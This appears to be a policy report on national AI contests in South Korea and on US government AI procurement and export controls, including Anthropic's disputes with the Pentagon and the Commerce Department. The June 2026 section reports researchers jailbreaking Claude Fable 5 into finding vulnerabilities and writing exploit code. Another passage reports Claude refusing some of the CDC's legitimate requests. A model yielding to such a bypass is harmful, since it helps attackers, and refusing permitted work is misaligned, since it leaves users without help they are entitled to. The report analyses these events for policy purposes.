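The ministry changed the scoring for round two. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depended on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and software tool use. Members of the public joined the professional users in evaluating the models. The ministry announced the result on 18 August 2026 without naming the leaders in each category, then named them two days later after criticism. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026)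 gives the figures.

| Part of the score | Points available | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Benchmark run by NIA, a Korean public agency | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.8 |
| 49 professional users | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 17.6 out of 25 for both user groups |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | See above |

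Motif was eliminated even though its Motif 3 had scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry said this score made Motif 3 the strongest model from any country except the United States and China. Ryu explained that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application.

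Motif asked for its detailed scores and a reassessment, though it said it did not want its place back. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four. The ministry appears to have divided each index score by four to fit a 25-point category. But no model in the contest came near 100 on the index, so most of those 25 points went unused.

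Small differences in other scores could therefore outweigh a large difference in measured ability. The first and last teams were 2.4 points apart in the experts' scores and 5 apart in the users'. According to Kan and colleagues, Motif came last in both. If so, LG would have made up 2.4 points on Motif in the experts' scores and needed fewer than two more from the users to overtake it.

Whether that was the wrong result depends on how good the user tests were. A model that scores well on science questions may still be slow, expensive or irritating, and the state wanted a model that companies would use. Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the index. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). But Kan and colleagues report that the user testers knew whose model they were using.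 LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, unlike Motif, so a blind test would have been an easy way to guard against bias.

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage went through to round three with about 1,000 B200 chips each.

### Safety in the scoring

Safety counted for little in the scoring. In round one it was part of NIA's benchmark, which was worth 10 points and also covered mathematics, knowledge and long texts. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a member of the same international network as Britain's, helped assess safety and reliability. In round two the NIA benchmark was worth 15 points and covered seven areas. If the areas had equal weight, safety and reliability together were worth about 4.3 points out of 100. The best team was only 0.35 points above the average on the whole benchmark, so safety can hardly have decided which teams stayed in.

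The ministry praised LG's model for its reliability and risk management. But it set a minimum standard for independence and reported none for safety. Naver could be eliminated because of its image encoder, yet the published scoring included no rule that would have removed a team whose model gave useful advice on making a weapon. Since the teams promised to open their models to others, requiring them to pass a minimum safety test before release would have been more useful than awarding a few points for safety afterwards.

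The safety institute also had a conflict of interest, because it belongs to ETRI, a state research institute that was competing in NC AI's consortium. The connection evidently did not save NC AI, which was eliminated in that round, but a tester should not share a parent body with a contestant.

### Learning that spreads

In their research survey *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), Juhász, Lane and Rodrik set out the standard economic reasons for industrial policy. Firms learn from each other's work, some investments pay only if other firms invest at the same time, and an industry may need public inputs such as specialised training. They find that newer studies, which better separate a policy's effects from what would have happened anyway, are generally more favourable to industrial policy than older ones.

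Lane found that the heavy and chemical industries South Korea's government promoted from 1973 to 1979 grew faster than other manufacturing industries and kept their lead after the programme ended. The industries that bought from them also gained.

Staff of KAIST, a leading science university, worked as key researchers in four of the AI contest's five original consortia, so methods could spread between rivals. The consortia also brought model developers together with Korean chip designers. Upstage, for example, has worked with FuriosaAI. FuriosaAI needs good models that run on its chips, and Korean developers need an alternative to Nvidia.

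Motif is the most impressive case. Kan and colleagues say it has fewer than 30 people and used about $15 million of computing to train Motif 3, including experiments, which is little more than the lowest estimate for Apertus. But Motif released its first pre-trained model in June 2025, before it received any help from the contest. Public chips probably let it grow faster, though it may have developed most of its expertise without them.

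### Poor information and favoured firms

Critics of industrial policy say that officials do not know which firms will succeed. Elimination rounds partly address this problem, because officials can see working models before they commit most of the money. Korean governments of the 1960s and 1970s had even better information because they tied much of their support to exports, and export sales showed which firms were competitive.

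The AI contest had no judge like that. The international index came closest, but developers can train models to score well on an index. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wants such scores to be a pass mark or carry a weight of 20–30%, because he says the national budget would otherwise be spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. He would measure usability by response times, running costs and results from workplace trials (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The ministry could go further and measure how much Korean companies pay to use each model. That would be hard to fake, and it would directly measure the adoption that the experts were trying to predict.

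A public contest can also produce worse information if good firms stay away. Losing makes a company look technically weak to its customers, so Naver had little to gain from a second attempt. Several academics have asked the government to help eliminated teams put their work to use, which would make entering less risky.

India has avoided much of this by spreading its support. Its IndiaAI Mission, worth 10,000 crore rupees (about $1.14 billion), subsidises chips for developers and backs selected firms, such as Sarvam AI, to build models for Indian languages. It has no knockout rounds, so a promising company does not lose support because testers preferred a famous rival, but a weak company can also keep its support for longer. Singh and Sengupta warn that India may acquire "sovereign inputs" without "sovereign outcomes", because it has no coordinated way to update models, correct their biases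 and monitor them after release. South Korea's contestants at least have to produce a testable model in each round, though the winners' models will need the same maintenance after state support ends.

The second objection is that favoured firms capture the programme. Naver's disqualification is good evidence against this, since it was one of the country's largest technology companies and supplied chips to the project. Motif's exit looks worse, because the tiny start-up had the best index score but lost to teams that included two large business groups, partly on criteria that favour size, such as ecosystem impact. The ministry also agreed the criteria with the companies it was judging. Consultation helps officials avoid foolish tests, but it leaves out firms that have not yet entered.

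Renting the chips creates a more ordinary conflict of interest, because SK Telecom, a remaining contestant, has also been a supplier. A ministry official put the cost of round three at about 40 billion won per team for six months. For 1,000 chips, that is roughly 9,100 won ($6.80) per GPU-hour, more than three times the rate DeepSeek used to price its training. The price may be fair, since B200s are newer and much faster than DeepSeek's chips, but the government should still publish how much of the money goes to SK Telecom.

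### Stopping a team and stopping a programme

Rodrik has long argued that governments do not need to pick winners reliably if they can stop supporting losers. South Korea has shown that it can drop even a powerful team, but it has found it much harder to decide whether the contest itself should continue.

In August 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changed every three to six months. By September his ministry was reviewing the whole project, including whether to hold the last round (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Bae then promised to finish the project. The government has postponed its choice of two finalists from the end of 2026 to February 2027, and has admitted that rapid progress abroad has made its original goals harder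 to reach.

South Korea now also plans a separate frontier programme, worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), to compete with the leading Chinese open models from March 2027. The state will buy shares instead of giving grants, and companies must match its investment with private money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, says 3.9 trillion won will be spent on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data.

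Bae justifies keeping both programmes by saying that industry also needs cheaper, faster and more specialised models. This is sensible, since a factory checking welds has little use for a frontier model. But the first project originally aimed to come within 5% of the frontier. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said it was meant to build a frontier model, and asked the government to define what the new programme should achieve. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that anyone would choose the existing project's models if the frontier programme succeeded (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

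Changing the goal is reasonable when the technology changes, but it can also let a government justify almost any project after the fact. Bae could reduce this risk by setting a new test for the old contest before February, such as a number of paying users or a cost per task, and agreeing to end support if neither finalist meets it.

Private co-investment gives the frontier programme some of the discipline the contest lacked, because investors lose their own money if they choose badly. That discipline may be weaker than it looks, since a company might pay its share mainly to get scarce chips. A single large programme also gives up the advantage of backing several teams at once, which let Motif emerge.

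The ministry intends to hold the frontier tender after the National Assembly votes on the budget in December, and could choose a lead developer as early as February, according to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网 (*韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型*, 2026). LG, SK Telecom and Upstage may therefore have to write bids for the new programme while they are still finishing their models for the old one.

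## United States: what the government demands when it buys AI

In August 2025 the US government began offering its agencies leading AI models for about a dollar a year. Less than seven months later, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using one of them, Claude. Its maker, Anthropic, had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute can only ask developers to cooperate, but a government buying AI can write its demands into the contract. The US government has used that power to require better security and to remove safety limits.

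### The dollar deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. Through its OneGov programme, it negotiates a single agreement with each software company for any agency to use. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency. GSA's existing price was $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Google and Anthropic made similar offers the same month.

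| Supplier | Offer of August 2025 | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | Half price for metered use, until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 (reports differ on whether this was per agency or per user) | 40% off metered use |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | First offer extended twice, until 28 February 2027 |

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reported that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. GSA later raised the figure to 3.5 million and credited the AI agreements with savings of about $1.4 billion. That is about $400 per employee, more than twice the old price of ChatGPT Enterprise, so the total probably counts several products at full price for people who may never have opened them. If an agency would have bought 1,000 subscriptions but received 5,000, it saved at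 most the price of 1,000.

### When the first year ended

OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026. It charges agencies for the tokens they use, at half the usual rate, with no minimum order. Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026). It then moved to metered pricing too, and opened the discount to state, local and tribal governments (Anthropic, *Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). Google has not announced a new price. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the 47-cent offer would run for another three and a half months.

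With metered pricing, an agency doesn't pay for idle accounts, but its bill is hard to predict. In *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, Wilkinson (2026) quotes an analyst who warns that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost. Suppose 950 of an agency's 1,000 staff each use $2 worth of tokens a month at list price, and the other 50 each use $400 worth because they run coding agents. At half price, the agency pays about $131,000 a year, less than the old flat rate. If another 50 staff start using agents as heavily, the bill rises to about $251,000.

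Critics had expected the year of nearly free access to weaken the government's bargaining position. Federal purchasing rules warn against suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract and recover the money later. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told a seminar that most people stay with a tool because switching is so much trouble. She argued that agencies should settle their exit terms while the tools were still nearly free, because their leverage "will not survive renewal", according to FedScoop.

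One reply is that GSA signed agreements with several suppliers, so an agency can leave one that becomes too expensive. The first renewals partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered large discounts without a minimum spend, which they would hardly have needed to do if agencies couldn't leave. But both also dropped the dollar price within a month of each other. Competition limits what any one company can charge, but an agency whose staff can no longer work without a chatbot still has to buy one.

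President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 inadvertently tested how quickly agencies could stop using Claude. GSA removed it that day from USAi, its platform for offering agencies several companies' models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Defense Department had six months to do the same. The dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They suggest that agencies can quickly replace an office chatbot if another is available, but that a model built into weapons planning or a contractor's software takes far longer to replace.

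Cutting off access is also easier than replacing the work. The health department told staff to look for "dependencies" and alternatives only after the order had arrived. A new model may also answer the same question differently. Carvao, in an article on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, writes that changing supplier may change what an agency's system flags or misses in public comments, for example. The agency would have to test the replacement on its own work, and few agencies had reason to do that while everything cost a dollar.

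The deals may have harmed competition more among companies outside them. A start-up cannot give its product to 3.5 million people for a year, so it never gets the chance to show that it is better.

### What a supplier has to show

A company that wants to sell cloud software to federal agencies needs a security authorisation under a scheme called FedRAMP. The company must document its protections, have them assessed and keep reporting on them. The most demanding ordinary level, High, covers sensitive but unclassified work. To reach this level, Anthropic built a separate product, Claude for Government, which became generally available at High in September 2026. Anthropic is still seeking the lower Moderate authorisation for its standard business product.

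The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules specific to buying AI. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-22, directs agencies to avoid lock-in, for example by ensuring they can move their data to another supplier. It also bars companies from training public models on unpublished government data without permission. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test AI systems and assess their effects before using them for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. That duty falls on the agency, which may know little about how the model works.

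Political bias has its own rules. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which complained that one company's model had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as America's founders. The order says that language models bought by agencies must be truthful and politically neutral. In December OMB explained what a supplier has to hand over:

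- its policy on acceptable uses
- a document describing the model, such as a model card, which usually covers training, known risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the neutrality rules.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. If a model breaks the rules and the supplier fails to correct it, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

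These are mainly duties to disclose, and neither the order nor the memo sets a pass mark. A buyer could run a partial test by asking a model for 100 speeches in favour of various policies and 100 against them. If the model refused 5 of the first and 30 of the second, it would be failing to treat both sides evenly. But the test could not show whether a model's answer about vaccines is slanted or accurate.

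The order's aim is reasonable, since a tax office needs software that treats voters of both parties alike. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour, which is itself a political judgement. A later president could keep the same clause and name a different dogma. Developers would then have to satisfy whichever party was in power, or sell the government a separate version.

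In March 2026 GSA proposed a much broader clause for AI contracts, which would have let the government use a supplier's system for any lawful purpose. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, accepts that the clause addressed real gaps. Agencies often had inadequate rights to test a model, too little information about its components and no easy way to leave a supplier. But the draft combined these protections with rules on where systems could come from, control over how agencies used them, and political conditions. A company willing to let officials test its model might still refuse to give up every limit on its use, and the draft would have made it accept both or lose the sale.

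*Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, accused officials of rewriting purchasing rules so that no company could repeat Anthropic's refusal. GSA's renewed agreement with OpenAI includes the agency's "AI terms and conditions" to protect government data, but the announcement does not set them out. Agencies and the public should be able to read them, since they apply to tools that millions of officials can use.

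### Why Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

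That autumn, the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law had not been written to address.

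The limit on weapons rests on unreliability, a technical fault that a later model might not have, so it could in principle be lifted. But a better model would strengthen the objection to surveillance, because it could piece together more about more people.

The department thought that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to use a lawful weapon. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said he had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over the military. Two incidents also worried officials. They said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call to request an exception to one of the limits, which would be impractical during a battle. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had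 no objection.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, put the case well. It argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". An aircraft maker can publish a maximum safe speed, but the air force may exceed it at its own risk. Anthropic's terms were stricter because they prohibited the use altogether.

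The word "veto" still exaggerates what the company could do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping that use, so its only protection was the contract. The department had accepted the same terms for more than a year, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The department was always free to buy from someone else, and AFPI's argument is a good reason to do so.

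Safeguards can obstruct legitimate public work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. The incident supports having a government version with fewer filters, which the military already had.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could have been justified, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

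Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use its products for sabotage or spying. Congress passed it because information technology had become a global industry and the defence department's networks were exposed to attack. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult officials, conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

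Under Secretary Emil Michael made the written case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close".

In court the department dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Nobody can completely rule that out, because failing to find a hidden fault in testing does not prove there is none. The same is true of every other supplier, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, based partly on the company's public criticism.

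### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day in March because the department had relied on two laws. The California court suspended the measures later that month. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing and had broken the 2010 law. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic. She rejected the company's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

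The other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In April, the judges declined to suspend the designation. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the harm of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

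On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement. The 2010 law refers to sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers "any person", which makes it easier to use against an American company. The judges also differed over how far they should question a defence secretary's judgement, and this disagreement matters more for the next supplier that refuses a demand.

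On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

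For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain while the rest of the government buys it. GSA signed its expanded agreement with Anthropic on 27 October, eight months after it withdrew Claude from USAi. Anthropic said civilian agencies' use of Claude had grown about 20-fold in a year.

### Chinese models in contractors' tools

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives also want to use federal contracts to exclude Chinese AI. Their report of 20 November 2026 found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, good and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models,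 according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

A ban that covers "contract work" could reach far beyond the software that agencies buy. A contractor might write a payroll system for the Navy with a coding tool, without knowing that the tool runs on a Chinese model. To comply, the contractor would have to ask the toolmaker which model it used, and the toolmaker would have to answer honestly. The ban could at least make suppliers disclose which models they use, which would be useful whatever the country of origin.

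The security argument is stronger for some uses than for others. A model could insert weaknesses into code or give slanted answers about Taiwan, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines need not send data to China. A rule based on nationality is easy to write, but it would exclude a harmless Chinese model that sorts invoices and admit a badly secured American one. As in the case against Anthropic, officials would exclude a model because they distrust its developer, without having to find a fault in the model.

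The chairs' recommendation to build American alternatives is sensible. Without such alternatives, a ban would push small contractors towards the few companies that sell closed models and increase the dependence that OMB tells agencies to avoid.

### Contracts as a substitute for legislation

A buyer can act much faster than a legislature. Seven weeks after Hegseth's memo on "any lawful use", one leading developer accepted a contract on those terms and another lost its place. The European Union took more than three years to get its first harmonised standard for AI. A contract can also be more exact than a statute, because the buyer knows what the system is for and can specify the version, the test and the penalty. If developers sell the same version to everyone, a clause in a federal contract could protect people who have never dealt with the government.

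Purchasing rules improve safety only if the buyer wants safety. In this dispute, the supplier had set the limits and the buyer used its power to remove them. Tillipman notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had described governance processes as obstacles to eliminate. A different administration might ask for stricter limits, but any buyer has a stronger motive to prevent harm to itself than harm to others. An agency demands FedRAMP because it would suffer if a model leaked its files. It has less reason to restrict the use of a model to watch millions of citizens, who would bear the harm but have no part in negotiating the contract. Purchasing rules are therefore a better tool for security and reliability than for protecting the public from the government.

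The government also has less leverage over large developers than its size suggests. Anthropic gave up a defence agreement worth at most $100 million a year. Hegseth's ban on contractors was the larger threat. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they came back into force, which is at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. Most of the pressure came from a measure that a judge found unlawful, and even that did not change the company's mind. A small firm that depended on one federal customer would probably have given in.

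Competition helped the department more than its threats did, because it needed only one good supplier to accept its terms, and OpenAI did. Competition helps buyers get stricter safety when they want it, but here it favoured the company willing to accept fewer written limits. The practical effect of those limits is less clear. Tillipman (2026) points out that OpenAI kept control of its safety systems and supplies its models only through the cloud, which may restrict the military more than Anthropic's written prohibitions would have. She considers the lack of rights to inspect and audit the system a bigger failure than the wording about lawful use. That seems right, because without those rights neither Congress nor the department can check whether a limit works.

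The government can also drop its terms quickly. The Biden administration issued a memo on buying AI responsibly in September 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it about six months later. OpenAI's current agreement with GSA ends on 31 December 2028, 20 days before the next president takes office. A developer has little reason to redesign its products around a clause that the government may drop after an election.

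In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this kind of regulation flexible but "profoundly inadequate". The best evidence against this view is FedRAMP, which began as an OMB memo in 2011, lasted under presidents of both parties, and was written into law by Congress in 2022. It dealt with a problem every agency had, and companies had already spent money on complying by the time Congress acted. A rule that agencies may buy only models tested by CAISI, the government's own evaluator, could develop the same way. OMB could introduce the rule with a memo, but only Congress could prevent the next administration from revoking it.

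## June 2026: two leading models withdrawn on a US order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. In the dispute over military use, the government had mostly used its power as a buyer, but the June order affected people who had no contract with the US government, including officials of allied governments.

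### From launch to return

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new frontier model before trusted partners get it |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few partners |
| 10 June | A well-known figure publishes a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 on X |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order arrives at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic disables both models |
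| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 starts to return worldwide |

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer. Anthropic gave Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use it to find and repair software flaws.

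American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it would have covered a Canadian programmer at a bank in Chicago. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that enforcing such a rule selectively on a shared cloud service was impractical.

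### The case for the order

The Commerce Department did not explain its security concern in any detail in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

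US officials feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse such models. On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic replied that the researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix its faults, which defenders do every day. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after the order. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every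 new release.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. The government could have published its own evidence but did not. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong before and after the repair.

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they knew how serious the problem was. Fable had been public for three days, and the same jailbreak might have unlocked something worse. A short pause while testers checked would have been reasonable. But it should have applied to everyone, because criminals in the US can use a jailbreak as easily as those abroad, and ordinary foreign users are no more dangerous than American ones. The government probably chose export controls because it could use them immediately. Bove (2026), in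 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wants Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts.

### The terms for lifting it

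In a letter described by Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming work more often than before. The company promised the US government earlier access to important new models, help from its engineers during testing, and computing power for research.

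Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, which would favor Anthropic, the company that proposed the scale. But officials in June had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, and a shared scale might have led them to a narrower response. If the scale is widely adopted, it will be a de facto standard that companies wrote hastily because of a US order.

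The episode also affected OpenAI, which later in June limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and delayed the full release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The framework of 2 June was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best models and had good reason to agree. By October, Trump's new AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

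### What testing gave Britain

In the weeks before Fable's launch, the AI Security Institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards by attacking them. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak.

This work gave Britain no right to use the model. Downing Street asked the White House to exempt the UK from the order and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The institute's staff presumably lost access too, since the order made no exception for allied testers.

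Testing did give ministers some independent knowledge. They could ask people who had attacked Fable's safeguards whether the American alarm was justified, instead of relying on the word of the company or a foreign government. This helps in a negotiation, but it does not help a hospital whose software has stopped working. A government that wants continued access has to negotiate for it separately, preferably before it agrees to lend its testers.

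The tests did not protect Anthropic much either. American and British officials had both examined the safeguards before launch, but the order still came three days later.

### Who lost what

The immediate damage was fairly small. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable in three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig warned that the order might matter most to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. A company can avoid automatic upgrades by specifying which version its software uses and testing a new one before switching.

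Cyber defenders lost more, because no other model was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The Next Web lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, among the organisations that lost access without notice. Days earlier, ENISA had been negotiating with Anthropic over access to Mythos. The end of the controls did not immediately restore access for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could regain access.

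*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) warns that repeated orders of this kind would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind their American competitors. That did not happen with Fable, because American companies lost access to it too. Their complaints, and the risk to an American company preparing to sell its shares, probably helped to end the controls quickly.

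A future order could last longer. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and whether they can block them. If developers build these checks, the government will be able to cut off only foreign nationals, and American customers will have little reason to object.

### How allies responded

Several plans for technological independence appeared in the same month, but some came before the order, so they were not responses to it. In early June, the European Union launched its "tech sovereignty" initiative to greatly expand data centres and chip production. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner in charge, said Europe should avoid "risky dependencies" on one company or country (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Canada announced its plan days before the order, and Britain's AI Hardware Plan dates from 8 June. None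 of the three plans could have kept Fable running, though the order made them all look prescient.

The European Commission responded mildly. It began to assess the effects on EU users and warned that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Virkkunen called for cooperation on frontier AI and said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option".

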